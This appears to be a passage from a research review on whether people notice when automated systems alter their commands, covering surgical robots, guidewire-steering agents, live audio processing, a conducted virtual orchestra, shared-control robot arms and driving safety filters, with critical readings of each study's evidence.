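In most laboratory tasks, the background stays still and only the participant and the computer move the cursor. In a patient, breathing and heartbeat move the tissue as well. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that an agent slows an instrument by 2 mm/s and the surgeon's impression of its speed has noise of 2 mm/s, for a d′ of 1. If the tissue behind the tip also moves unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 2 mm/s, the combined noise is

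√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 mm/s

and d′ falls to about 0.7. The surgeon may anticipate some of a regular heartbeat, which would make the loss smaller. But moving tissue also gives the surgeon something else to blame, so it should make attribution harder even when the surgeon notices that something is off.

Many surgical robots provide little or no touch feedback from the instrument. Du, Yi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Surgeon-Robot Cooperative Performance in Robot-Assisted Intravascular Catheterization*, identify this as an obstacle to cooperation between surgeon and robot. An instrument may slow down because an agent is holding it back or because it is pressing against tissue. A surgeon who holds the instrument directly can feel the tissue resist. At a console without force feedback, the surgeon sees the instrument slow down in both cases and feels no resistance in either.

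The camera shows only the result, so surgeons would have to keep track of their own hand movements to spot a change. People in the drawing experiments tracked theirs poorly.

### A drill that stops by itself

Surgeons can easily notice when navigated control alters their commands, but they may misinterpret the alteration. Before the operation, someone marks on a scan of the patient where drilling is safe. Cameras then track the drill, and the system switches it off at the edge of that region. Strauß, Schaller and colleagues studied navigation functions, including this one, in a series of 41 patients (*Clinical experience with navigation functions for temporal bone surgery*).

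In the most informative experiment, 14 people at or near the end of medical school operated on artificial skulls. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012) report the surgical results in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*. The participants performed a mastoidectomy, in which the surgeon removes infected bone behind the ear without injuring nearby structures such as the facial nerve. Each participant practised twice without assistance, then did the operation once with navigated control and once without. They also pressed a pedal whenever they heard a sound, as a measure of spare attention.

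| | Without navigated control | With navigated control |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Duration | 64 min | 100 min |
| Workload rating (0–20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration rating (0–20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Response to the sound | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Excess tissue removed | 1,793 mm³ | 464 mm³ |
| Infected tissue left behind | 449 mm³ | 688 mm³ |

Participants' heart rates rose less with navigated control, even though they found the work harder. To test situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the operation), the experimenters interrupted them and asked about distances, completed steps, the patient's anatomy and the time remaining, but not about what the system had done. Only the answers about anatomy were reliably worse with navigated control, averaging 1.0 correct out of 3 compared with 1.64 without it.

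Much of the frustration seems to have come from false stops. When something blocked the cameras' view of the drill, the system switched the drill off, even if it was nowhere near a boundary. Participants would almost certainly have noticed the stop, but to find out why it had happened, they had to look up from the microscope and check a separate screen.

Luz and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes mistook these stops for a sign that they had reached the boundary, and so left bone that they should have removed. That would be a misattribution that could harm patients, since infected tissue left behind can cause another infection. But nobody asked participants what they thought each stop meant, and they may instead have lost patience during a longer and more frustrating operation.

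The measurement method probably does not explain the extra tissue left behind. The experimenters compared every skull with the one an experienced surgeon had picked as the best result. That reference skull was one of the 14 drilled with navigated control, so it counted as having no leftover tissue. The other 13 must therefore have averaged about 741 mm³ of leftover tissue, so excluding the reference makes the disadvantage of navigated control slightly larger.

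The research group also had 21 medical students practise the operation five times, 11 with navigated control and 10 without. All of them then operated without it, and neither group injured any of the protected structures. Practising with the system did not reliably affect workload or situation awareness. However, the students knew that the system was off, so the experiment does not show whether they would notice if it failed.

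Seven experienced surgeons later showed a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. With navigated control, the quality of their simulated operations improved and their physical signs of effort fell, but they took longer and reported a higher workload. In another experiment, 18 surgeons compared navigated control with distance control, which provides information but leaves the drill running. Distance control protected patients as well as the automatic stop did, with fewer unwanted effects on duration, workload and situation awareness. When a system only informs surgeons, they don't have to work out whether it has altered a command, although they may still misunderstand the information.

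### An agent that steers a guidewire

An agent that steers continuously offers a closer test of shared control than an automatic stop, which is abrupt. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using such an agent. Ten specialists in treating the brain's blood vessels, one radiology resident and two medical students steered a guidewire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, from the aorta into one of two branches in the neck, while watching live X-ray images.

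An operator controls a guidewire only by pushing or pulling it and by rotating it. Participants used a slider that sent both commands to a robot. Depending on the mode, the agent showed recommendations on a screen, took over one of the two movements, or took over both. When it took over one movement, it replaced the operator's commands for that movement and left the commands for the other unaltered.

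The 11 participants with a background in interventional radiology gave usability scores and ranked six modes. Eight of them ranked steering the wire by hand first.

| Mode | Runs that reached the target | Median usability (0–100) | Median rank (1 = best) | Ranked last by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot without agent | 95% | 75.0 | 3 | 0 of 11 |
| Agent gives advice only | 92–97% | 57.5 | 4 | 4 of 11 |
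| Agent advances, person rotates | 38% | 50.0 | 6 | 6 of 11 |
| Agent rotates, person advances | 92–97% | 72.5 | 4 | 0 of 11 |
| Agent does both for part of the route | 92–97% | 77.5 | 3 | 1 of 11 |

When the agent advanced the wire, participants could not anticipate what it would do. It sometimes pushed before they had finished rotating the tip, and it trapped the wire in wrong branches. This mode also had the highest average ratings for effort (3.7 out of 5) and frustration (3.0). When the agent controlled rotation instead, participants could wait until the tip pointed the right way and then push. They could also slow down or stop before a difficult junction.

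A badly rotated wire does no harm until it advances into the wrong branch, so an operator who controls the advance can hold the wire still until the agent corrects its mistake. An operator who controls only the rotation has to keep up with the agent. Operators may therefore need less insight into an agent's plans if they keep control of the movement that is harder to undo.

The difference in ratings has other possible explanations. Participants reached the target far less often when the agent advanced the wire, and people's ratings tend to follow their results. Participants also complained about the delay between their commands and the robot's movement, especially when rotating. When the agent rotated the wire, they no longer had to use the more awkward control, and several thought the agent rotated better than they did. The comparison is also statistically weak. After correction for multiple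 comparisons, usability differed reliably only between the agent that advanced the wire and the one that took over both movements. No two modes differed reliably in workload.

None of these scores measures detection, since participants knew which movements the agent controlled. A low usability score also doesn't show that participants noticed altered commands. Usability was poor even in the advice mode, where the agent altered nothing, and four of the 11 clinicians ranked that mode last. They found the advice hard to follow because it changed quickly and seemed counterintuitive.

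Fischer and colleagues hypothesized that the shared modes would improve performance while preserving the clinicians' sense of agency. But the scales they report cover workload, usability and preference, so they don't show whether the clinicians' sense of agency was preserved.

In one version of the mode in which the agent did both movements, participants held down a red button to let it steer and released the button to take back control. The positions where they released it are consistent with their stopping the agent when it chose a wrong branch, which would mean they noticed its mistakes in the X-ray image. However, they already knew the agent was steering, and a wire in the wrong artery is much easier to notice than a slightly altered movement. To measure how quickly they noticed, one would need the time between the wire entering the wrong branch and the participant releasing the button.

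An agent that makes mistakes may still be useful if people can correct them. Working alone, the agent reached the target in 81% of simulated runs but 23% of runs in the physical model. Clinicians using the same agent in the better shared modes succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they did not reliably beat clinicians who used the robot without an agent. The physical model had no blood flow, pulse or flexible vessel walls, so participants had fewer competing explanations for an unexpected movement than they would in a patient.

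### Better performance without a test of noticing

Other research systems have made surgical tasks easier, but their evaluations did not test whether users noticed the help. In *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2022), shared control on a research version of the da Vinci roughly halved how far users moved the hand controller and how often they had to disconnect it to reposition their hands. The average task time fell from 45.7 to 39.3 seconds. The reduced hand movement ought to be a strong clue that the system is helping, but the experiment measured only performance.

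*Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* reports that novices' workload fell more quickly with assistance in simulated eye surgery. Lower workload might leave them more attention for checking the robot, or it might mean they had stopped checking.

*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes a drilling robot for spinal surgery that uses the surgeon's gaze to decide how to divide control. With three participants, the shared mode did better on safety and physical effort than full robot control or full human control. People constantly move their eyes without planning to, so a surgeon could change the robot's share of control by accident. The evaluation doesn't show whether the participants knew who had control at a given moment.

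Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, come closer to measuring the alteration itself. In their simulated task, the tool receives the sum of the operator's force and the agent's:

f = u_h + u_a

An agent that agrees with the operator still alters the command, unlike in blending, because the alteration is always u_a. If the operator pushes forward with 0.02 newtons, the tool receives twice that force when the agent does the same, and no force when the agent pushes back equally hard. Both have the same maximum force, so neither can overpower the other at full strength.

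Zhang and colleagues had two people test agents trained with either a simulated partner that learned alongside the agent or a fixed, spring-like one. Agents trained with the learning partner opposed the operators' commands more. Those trained with the fixed partner helped the operators finish faster and succeeded in every recorded trial. An operator could notice such opposition, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether these two did.

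In this set-up, evidence of the agent's interference would appear in the gap between the handheld stylus and the simulated tool, from which the program calculated the operator's force at 1.7 newtons per metre. To hold the tool still against an opposing force of 0.02 newtons, the operator must keep the stylus about 12 millimetres ahead of it (0.02/1.7 = 0.0118 metres). An operator who could see both positions might spot this gap, but a surgeon at a console sees only the tool and would have to know fairly precisely where their own hand was to notice it.

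### A planned test of awareness

Geißler, Wedekind and colleagues (2009) set out to measure awareness directly in *Analyse seltener Fehler bei der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion im Operationssaal*. They were concerned that surgeons using navigated control might wrongly believe the automatic stop was on. The same equipment has a mode that only displays the drill's position, and the surgeon presses the same foot pedal in both modes. After frequent switching or a sudden complication, the surgeon may lose track of which mode is active. A surgeon who counts on the automatic stop may drill faster and less carefully near a nerve.

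In one planned experiment, surgeons would drill 13 marked areas in a plaster block, green where the stop should be on and red where it should be off. The experimenters would secretly manipulate the system so that the stop did not always match the color, and test how aware surgeons were of the mode. This design could produce both hit and false-alarm rates if the surgeons also judged areas where the system worked correctly. With only 13 areas, each surgeon's rates would be rough. If six areas were manipulated, one extra hit would raise the hit rate by 17 percentage points.

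The article reports only a pilot in which five surgeons drilled without navigated control. It showed that 500 mm³ was a suitable amount of material to remove in a minute, and the surgeons considered the block fairly realistic. They rated the mental demand at 1.4 out of 5, so surgeons would probably find it easier to keep track of the mode in this task than during a difficult operation.

Even an attentive surgeon may have little chance of noticing the error from the drill alone, because the drill behaves the same way in both modes while it stays inside the safe region. The modes first differ at the boundary, where the drill should stop but doesn't. If the drill is moving at 5 mm/s and the surgeon needs 200 milliseconds to react, it travels a millimetre past the boundary before the surgeon responds.

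## Studies of altered sound in live performance

Unlike surgeons at a robotic console, musicians can sometimes compare the altered sound with the original, because a voice or an acoustic instrument is heard in the room before software changes it. This should help them notice alterations, but few studies have tested whether it does. Most studies measured how much delay performers tolerate or collected performers' descriptions of how playing felt.

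### Mixing desks that adjust themselves

At a panel discussion, every open microphone makes it more likely that the loudspeakers will howl. A gain-sharing automatic mixer reduces this risk by dividing a fixed total gain among the microphones according to how much sound power each picks up. With two microphones receiving powers P₁ and P₂, the first gets a gain, in decibels, of

g₁ = 10 log₁₀(P₁ / (P₁ + P₂))

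When a second person joins in at the same volume, the mixer gives each person half the total gain, which turns the first person down by 3 dB.

Schmid, Ambros and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Just Noticeable Difference for Audio Latency*, cite about 1 dB as the smallest difference in level that people can hear. A 3 dB cut should be easy to hear by that standard, but speech rises and falls by more than 3 dB from one word to the next. The second voice also starts just as the first one drops, and the two together come out with the same power as the first voice had alone. The cut gets smaller if the second voice is quieter:

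| Second voice quieter by | Change to the first | Change to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | −3.0 dB | −3.0 dB |
| 3 dB | −1.8 dB | −4.8 dB |
| 6 dB | −1.0 dB | −7.0 dB |
| 10 dB | −0.4 dB | −10.4 dB |

The mixer can also exaggerate the engineer's adjustments. Suppose it measures levels after the faders, and the engineer raises one of two equally loud microphones by 6 dB. That microphone's share of the power grows from a half to about four-fifths, so its output rises by 8 dB. The other microphone's output falls by 4 dB, although nobody touched it. The difference between them is now 12 dB instead of the 6 dB the engineer wanted. The engineer might hear the second voice fade and reasonably assume that the speaker has leaned back.

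Other processors alter sound only under certain conditions. A compressor set to a ratio of 2:1 halves a fader movement (in decibels) while the singer is above a set level, but doesn't change it when the singer is quieter. A limiter lets almost nothing through above its ceiling. A feedback suppressor cuts a narrow band of frequencies where a howl is starting, and if it works, the engineer hears no howl.

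Pitch correction blends the note a singer produces with the nearest note of the scale. A singer who aims for an A at 440 Hz but sings a tenth of a semitone flat produces about 437.5 Hz. Full correction raises this by 2.5 Hz, which is within the 1 to 3 Hz that Schmid and colleagues give for the smallest audible difference. Correcting an error three times as large raises the pitch by 7.6 Hz, which should be easier to hear. If the engineer sends the corrected voice only to the audience, the singer cannot notice the correction.

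### Changing a voice while its owner speaks

When software shifts the pitch of the voice that speakers hear in their headphones, they shift their own pitch the other way, an adjustment that *Auditory Cortex Processes Variation in Our Own Speech* describes as unconscious. According to *Temporal malleability to auditory feedback perturbation is modulated by rhythmic abilities*, such corrections begin about 120 to 200 milliseconds after the change, well before the people in Castiello's reaching experiments could call out that a target had moved. However, a speaker can correct their pitch automatically and still notice that their voice sounds odd.

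It is unclear how a singer would respond to hearing their own voice pitch-corrected through headphones. Suppose they sing 20 cents flat (a cent is a hundredth of a semitone) and the software removes the error. If they compare what they hear with the note they intended, it sounds right and they have no reason to adjust. If they compare it with the pitch they sang, it sounds 20 cents sharp, so they might sing even flatter and increase the error the software has to correct. The speech experiments shifted the voices people heard away from what they intended, so the results don't show which comparison singers would make.

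Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, changed whole words. Their 78 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science, had to name the colour in which a word appeared while ignoring what the word said. When "grey" appeared in green, for example, a participant would correctly say "green" but hear a recording of their own voice saying "grey". (The experiment was in Swedish, in which the two words sound alike.)

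The experimenters recorded the replacement words earlier in the same session and triggered them from a hidden control room. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* reports that the software added only 8 milliseconds of delay. Participants wore sound-isolating earmuffs with built-in loudspeakers, which played 8 to 10 dB above normal speaking level to drown out their real voices.

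According to Scientific American's *You Don't Know What You're Saying*, more than two-thirds of the changes went undetected when the wrong word began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the participant starting to speak. When asked on screen what they had just said, participants accepted the wrong word as their own in 85% of the undetected cases. In the other 15%, they didn't seem to notice that the word was different. If the 85% figure also held for changes within the 5 to 20 millisecond window, participants accepted the software's word as their own in over half of those trials.

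Lind and colleagues see this as evidence against the comparator model, since saying one word and hearing another should produce a large prediction error. They argue that people learn what they have said partly by listening to themselves. *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2015), a reply to a commentary, again contrasts this view with models in which speakers know exactly what they mean to say before they speak.

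However, the task made the wrong word unusually believable. Reading out the printed word is the typical mistake in this test, so a participant who heard "grey" had good reason to think they had misspoken. The typists who took the blame for errors that a program had inserted were in a similar position. A singer who heard a wrong word in a song they had performed many times would probably be more suspicious. It would also help to know how often participants denied saying words that they had said.

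Software can change the emotion in a voice without changing the words. In *Covert Digital Manipulation of Vocal Emotion Alter Speakers' Emotional States in a Congruent Direction*, Aucouturier and colleagues (2016) made people's voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid as they read aloud. Participants generally did not notice, but their mood tended to move towards the emotion they heard. An unnoticed alteration might therefore affect how a performer feels about a show.

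### Hearing oneself late

Performers on stage usually hear themselves through floor loudspeakers (wedges) or earphones (in-ear monitors), and digital processing delays this sound. Lester and Boley (2007) had performers on several popular instruments judge how objectionable various delays were. The longest acceptable delay ranged from possibly less than 1.4 milliseconds to 42 milliseconds, depending on the instrument and the monitors. Performers generally accepted more delay from wedges.

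Schmid and colleagues summarize other studies, which measured different things:

| Instrument | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital percussion | Quality rating | 10 ms about as good as none; 20 ms worse |
| Theremin | Detection | Players reliably noticed differences of 30 ms or more |
| Piano, with other players | Tolerance | 100 ms acceptable |
| Accordion, with other players | Tolerance | 20 ms acceptable |

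The percussion study also tested a delay that varied by 3 milliseconds either side of 10. Players rated this clearly worse than a steady 10 milliseconds, though the average was the same. *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (2025) therefore aims for a delay of about 10 milliseconds that varies by no more than 1. A steady delay, like other consistent alterations, may be easier to get used to.

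Schmid and colleagues measured detection more carefully. Participants pressed two keys, each of which played a tone, and chose the one that responded sooner. The experimenters halved the difference in delay between the keys whenever a participant got at least eight of ten trials right, and otherwise increased it by half. Someone guessing would score that well about 5% of the time. Because participants had to choose one of the keys, a general reluctance to report delays could not affect the result.

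The smallest difference in delay that the 34 participants in the analysis could reliably hear averaged 49 milliseconds when the faster key had no added delay, 27 milliseconds when it had an added delay of 64 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds when it had one of 512 milliseconds. In the first condition, individual results ranged from 10 to 129 milliseconds. More musically sophisticated participants tended to notice smaller differences.

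These thresholds seem hard to square with a performer who objects to 1.4 milliseconds. But performers can hear a short delay as a change in tone. A singer's voice reaches their ears almost immediately through the bones of the skull, and then again through the monitor. As ProSoundWeb, a trade publication, explains, the two copies reinforce some frequencies and cancel others. If they are equally loud and t seconds apart, the lowest frequency they cancel is

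f = 1/(2t)

With a delay of 1.4 milliseconds, the lowest cancelled frequency is about 357 Hz, in the middle of many singers' range. The cancelled frequencies change as a singer moves around in front of a wedge monitor but stay the same with in-ear monitors. According to ProSoundWeb, this is why wedges are more forgiving of delay.

Delay is a clue to performers that equipment is processing their sound, but it reveals little about what the equipment is doing. For example, a pitch corrector typically adds the same delay whether it changes a note or leaves it alone.

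### Direct sound, trained ears and the room

Players of unamplified instruments can compare the processed sound with the instrument's direct sound. According to *Real-time auralization for performers on virtual stages* (2023), direct sound takes less than 0.2 milliseconds to reach a violinist and about 1.5 milliseconds to reach a guitarist. Three common audio interfaces took between 4 and 17 milliseconds at their fastest settings, so the player hears the unaltered note first unless something blocks it. Open headphones let the direct sound through. In a University of York thesis, Kerry, a live-sound engineer, describes how in-ear monitors can cut performers off from the stage around them. Some engineers add microphones that feed the sound of the room into the performer's ears.

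Even with direct sound, the two versions may be hard to tell apart. Kerry cites experiments in which listeners began to hear a reflection as a separate sound only when it arrived roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds late. A guitarist whose altered note arrives 5 milliseconds after the original will probably hear a single note with a slightly different tone.

Training seems to help people notice added delay. In the percussion study, professionals were more aware of it than amateurs, which fits Schmid and colleagues' result. There is little basis for assuming the same advantage for gain or pitch changes.

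Other sounds can hide an alteration. Suppose an automatic mixer cuts a singer by 3 dB while the band, equally loud at the engineer's position, stays at the same level. The total level drops by only about 1.2 dB, or by 0.2 dB if the band has ten times the singer's power. Engineers can judge a single voice within a mix as well as the total, but they have to be listening to that voice at the time. Musicians can also blame other players for an alteration. In an experiment that Schmid and colleagues describe, people clapping together from separate rooms slowed down when the delay between them exceeded 11.5 milliseconds, because they started waiting for each other. A musician in that position could easily conclude that their partner was dragging.

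Unlike surgeons, sound engineers often have a meter that shows how far a processor is turning the sound down, and a bypass switch that lets them hear the sound without it. These tools help only if the engineer already suspects something or happens to look. No published experiment appears to test whether working sound engineers notice when software alters their adjustments. ProSoundWeb's *The “L” Word* comes closest, describing informal experiments with engineers from Whirlwind, an equipment maker, on when performers hear delay as an echo. These experiments address a different question, and they are weak evidence even on that question because they were informal.

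### Instruments that play between the notes

Some musicians deliberately share an instrument with an agent. In *Opening the Design Space*, Martin (2026) describes two years of improvising with synthesizers connected to a small neural network. The network follows his playing, and when he stops, it takes over the notes and up to seven controls that shape the sound. He tried having it take over after a pause of only 0.1 seconds. At 120 beats a minute, two notes per beat come 0.25 seconds apart, so the network can act between them.

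Martin compares the result to playing a continually changing device that he can "guide and adjust, but not fully control". He could take back control at any moment by playing. He also found it useful to see what the network was doing, because the synthesizer sounds the same whether a person or a network turns the knob. Later versions had lights that showed the current settings.

*Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (Wang, Martin et al., 2026) describes five duets, totalling 87 minutes, between Martin and Yichen Wang. Martin's instrument tended to drift, so he felt in control when it was stable. Wang's rarely did anything new unless she pushed it, so she felt in control when it was changing. By the fifth performance, Martin felt in control when his instrument was changing and Wang when hers was stable, although the instruments still behaved in the same way. During one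 sparse passage, Martin felt that he had tight control, while Wang felt that she had given up some of hers and needed to regain it.

This is a problem for the control ratings in many of the experiments above. One person could rate their control at 7 out of 10 because the machine did nothing unexpected, and another could give the same rating because it did something unexpected. Even the same person might mean something different by a 7 a month later.

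In both papers, artists reflect on instruments they built themselves, and neither paper measures detection. Martin and Wang knew that the networks were playing, so they had no hidden agent to discover, but they could still have been wrong about who made a particular change. Martin's software keeps timestamped logs of what it receives from the performer, so a researcher could play back short passages, ask who was in control, and compare the answers with the logs.

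### An orchestra that smooths the conductor's tempo

*Real-Time Control of a Virtual Orchestra by Recognition of Conducting Gestures* (Mermerci, Edström and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to a hidden agent, a museum installation in which visitors conduct a recording of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. A camera tracks their movements, and a program estimates the intended tempo from the time between beats. The designers tested three rules for this estimate with an orchestra musician, a professional conductor and a non-musician. The rules used only the latest interval between beats, the median of the last three, or a weighted average of the last three (weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6).

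Suppose someone beats steadily every 0.50 seconds, but one interval slips to 0.60. The first rule slows the orchestra for that whole interval. The average responds with 0.55, then 0.53, then 0.52 before returning to 0.50. The median ignores the slip completely. When the three participants tried to keep a steady tempo, the playback speed varied as follows:

| Rule | Standard deviation of speed (original tempo = 1) | Participants' impressions |
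|---|---|---|
| Latest interval | 0.215 | Unstable and hard to control |
| Median | 0.143 | Steady and intuitive |
| Weighted average | 0.150 | Solid, but less flexible than the median |

Participants thought the median rule felt most like conducting a real ensemble, even though it discarded some of their beats. The rule that followed every beat was described as a "goldfish orchestra" because it had no memory. With only three participants, the small difference between the median and average rules means little. The conductor's own tempo was also steadier with the average rule.

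The smoothing became a problem when participants wanted to change speed. If a conductor shortens the interval from 0.60 to 0.50 seconds, the median of the last three intervals is still 0.60 after the first new beat, so the program cannot yet distinguish a deliberate change from a slip. Mermerci and colleagues report that the system could take up to four beats to respond, whereas real players can sense a change within one beat.

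The orchestra musician, who had no training as a conductor, kept beating faster until the recording caught up. The professional conductor tried to signal a faster tempo while staying together with the orchestra, as one would in a concert hall, and the tempo didn't change. "They are not listening," said the conductor, who was right that something was ignoring the new tempo. When the two later saw the median formula, both said that real players would also ignore an occasional stray beat.

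## User studies of understanding and trust

Most people who use an assistive robot or a partly automated car know that an agent shares control with them. Participants in the studies below also knew this, or had at least heard it was possible, so they could say how much they trusted the agent and whether it seemed to understand them. Few of the studies tested whether participants could tell when the agent had altered a particular command.

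### More help and more trust

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people steer a robot arm in the next room. Participants watched the arm on a screen and moved a handle to keep the arm's tip on a target that followed a wavy path for ten seconds, while also tapping a rhythm from memory. The computer blended their command with the correct position, and the analysis compared robot shares (α) of 0.2 and 0.8.

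Participants had practised with the level of help announced. In the main experiment, they knew only that the level might change between rounds. After each round of five attempts, they rated how autonomous the robot had felt, and gave clearly higher ratings when the level was 0.8. Pan and colleagues conclude that participants perceived the level correctly. But the average distance from the target also fell from 2.2 to 0.8 centimetres, so participants could have guessed from their better results that the robot was doing more.

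Participants reported less cognitive load and more trust in the robot when it had the larger share of control (p < 0.001 for both). Two less subjective measures of load didn't reliably change. Errors in the short gaps between taps averaged 5.5% with the larger share and 7.5% with the smaller one, and a measure based on pupil size hardly differed. Participants may have felt less burdened simply because the task was going well.

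People who tracked the target less accurately also tended to trust the robot less (r = −0.56), but this correlation pools both levels of help, so it partly reflects the difference between them. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, participants may just have been more comfortable with a robot that performed better. The robot performed very well throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether participants would have trusted it less when it was wrong.

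Pan and colleagues found no clear interaction between cognitive load and the level of help in their effects on trust (p = 0.34), and suggest that the level of help may influence load and trust independently. The evidence for independence is thin, because they relied on differences in how much load people happened to report and had only two sets of ratings from each of 24 people. With more help, people who reported a higher load tended to trust the robot less, and a larger study might confirm that.

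The blending rule also gives a rough estimate of how well participants steered. If the robot's command was exact and the arm followed the blend perfectly, the error on the screen was (1 − α) times the participant's own error. Participants' own error would then be 2.16/0.8 ≈ 2.7 centimetres with little help and 0.83/0.2 ≈ 4.2 centimetres with a lot. They may therefore have steered worse when the robot helped more, as participants in Ueda and colleagues' joystick study seem to have done.

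A lag in the arm itself could also explain the difference, if it added about 0.7 centimetres of error at both levels. Even then, participants' own steering was off by about 2.6 centimetres while the screen showed an error of 0.8 centimetres. They had good reason to trust the robot, but could not easily see how much they depended on it.

### Why known help lowered felt control

People can trust a robot more while feeling less in control of it. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, 24 people steered a robot arm to a can in pairs of attempts and said which attempt in each pair had more assistance. After each pair, they also rated four statements about the second attempt, including that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will. Their ratings of all four indicated a weaker sense of agency as α rose from 0 to 1.

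Participants in the experiments with hidden help often felt more in control, at least until the computer took over nearly everything. Knowledge of the help alone is unlikely to explain why Collier and colleagues' participants responded differently. They had practised with a dial that set α and had just been thinking about assistance, but Inoue and colleagues found that help raised felt control even in people who knew about it.

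A likelier reason is that the two agents changed different aspects of people's commands. Ueda and colleagues' computer aimed at the same point as the participant, so it removed only the participant's errors. Collier and colleagues' robot always headed straight for the can, so it would also override a participant who preferred another good route, such as moving the arm sideways first and then forwards.

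Suppose the participant pushes the arm to the right while the robot wants to move it forwards at the same speed. The arm then departs from the participant's chosen direction by an angle of

θ = arctan(α / (1 − α))

| Robot's share (α) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between command and movement | 0° | 18° | 45° | 72° | 90° |

The angle grows fastest in the middle of the range. The ratings followed a similar pattern. They differed reliably between 0.25 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 0.75, but not between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1.

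The same arithmetic may explain why most participants couldn't detect a difference of 0.1 in α. In this example, a difference of 0.1 turns the arm by only 6 to 11 degrees, while a difference of 0.2 turns it by 14 to 23. Average thresholds in the walking and joystick experiments with deviated movements ranged from about 15 to 27 degrees. The match is only suggestive, because the participant's and robot's commands were presumably less than a right angle apart most of the time.

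Delay probably mattered as well. In Wen and colleagues' study, hidden help raised participants' ratings of control only when the dot responded at least 400 milliseconds late. Collier and colleagues added no such delay, so their participants could see almost at once that the arm wasn't going where they had pushed it. These participants also had little improvement to take credit for. The help shortened the arm's path, but they could steer until they were satisfied with its position, so the help probably seldom turned failure into success.

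Longer paths correlated with higher agency scores (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues describe as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. Because α affects both, the correlation doesn't show that better performance made participants feel less in control.

Help lowered participants' sense of agency, but this didn't lead them to refuse it. When they could set α themselves, its average was close to 1 for 20% of attempts and 0 for only 5%. For just over half of attempts, it was around 0.5, where the dial started, so many participants may have left the dial alone.

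### Forces on the steering wheel

A joystick user has to look at the robot arm to see what the agent did, but a driver can feel the agent turn the steering wheel. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road. The car kept a constant speed, and the automation steered along a pre-recorded path.

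Each person tried two ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a slight force, then gradually resumed once the driver had relaxed for a second. On every automated drive, the path led towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

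After each drive, participants rated how much control they had, how well the car had understood their intentions, and related matters. The more they and the automation pushed against each other, the less they felt that the car had understood them (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). This was the only one of 15 predictions about drivers' ratings that the data supported, and it remains significant after correction for 15 tests. In comments at the end, a few drivers also said they felt less in control because of forces that opposed their intentions.

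The car planned its path without taking account of what the driver wanted, so drivers who felt understood had presumably wanted to steer roughly where the path went anyway. A high rating for being understood may therefore show that the agent's path matched what the driver wanted, without showing that the agent would have detected a mismatch.

With haptic shared control, drivers tended to report feeling more in control on drives where they pushed against the automation more (β = 0.39). This finding needs confirmation because it comes from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Across both modes, drivers who reacted later to the failure also felt more in control, contrary to what George and colleagues had predicted. Both results may arise because overpowering the motor, or making a large correction at the last moment, gives drivers clear evidence that the car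 responds to their steering.

Drivers responded to the failure sooner with haptic shared control than with traded control. One reason may be that traded control let them disengage from the wheel, as one driver described doing. The two modes also used different criteria for when a response began, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experimenters had warned every driver that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive, so the study is weak evidence of how quickly an unsuspecting driver would notice.

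### Early corrections and last-moment takeovers

An agent can avoid large conflicts by acting sooner. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) tested this in a racing simulator with two safety filters, agents that alter a driver's commands to prevent accidents. Both filters used a neural network's estimate of the safety margin, V, which measures how close the car would come to leaving the track or hitting another car if it drove as safely as possible from then on. A related estimate, Q, gives the margin if the car first carries out a particular command, u.

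The last-moment filter did nothing until V fell to zero, then replaced the driver's command with the safest one it could find. The smooth filter chose the command closest to the driver's that satisfied

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 × V(x)

where x is the current situation. If the margin is 10, the next command must leave at least 7. If the driver uses up all the margin allowed each time, the following commands must leave at least 4.9 and then 3.4. The smooth filter therefore starts to act while a small correction is still enough.

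In practice, the program searched for a suitable command on a straight line between the driver's command and the safest one. The smooth filter therefore blends the two commands, using the smallest α that keeps the car safe enough, while the last-moment filter switches between α = 0 and α = 1.

Each of the 83 participants drove for five minutes without help. They then drove for ten minutes with the smooth filter (29 people), the last-moment filter (29) or no filter (25), and finished with another five minutes without help. The smooth filter altered commands for 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its changes were smaller (an average of 0.184 versus 0.305 on a measure that combined the steering and pedals).

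Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-moment filter, even though the smooth filter altered their commands more often. Drivers' sense of control may depend more on the size of the alterations than on their frequency. But the filters also differed in how early and how abruptly they acted, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the result.

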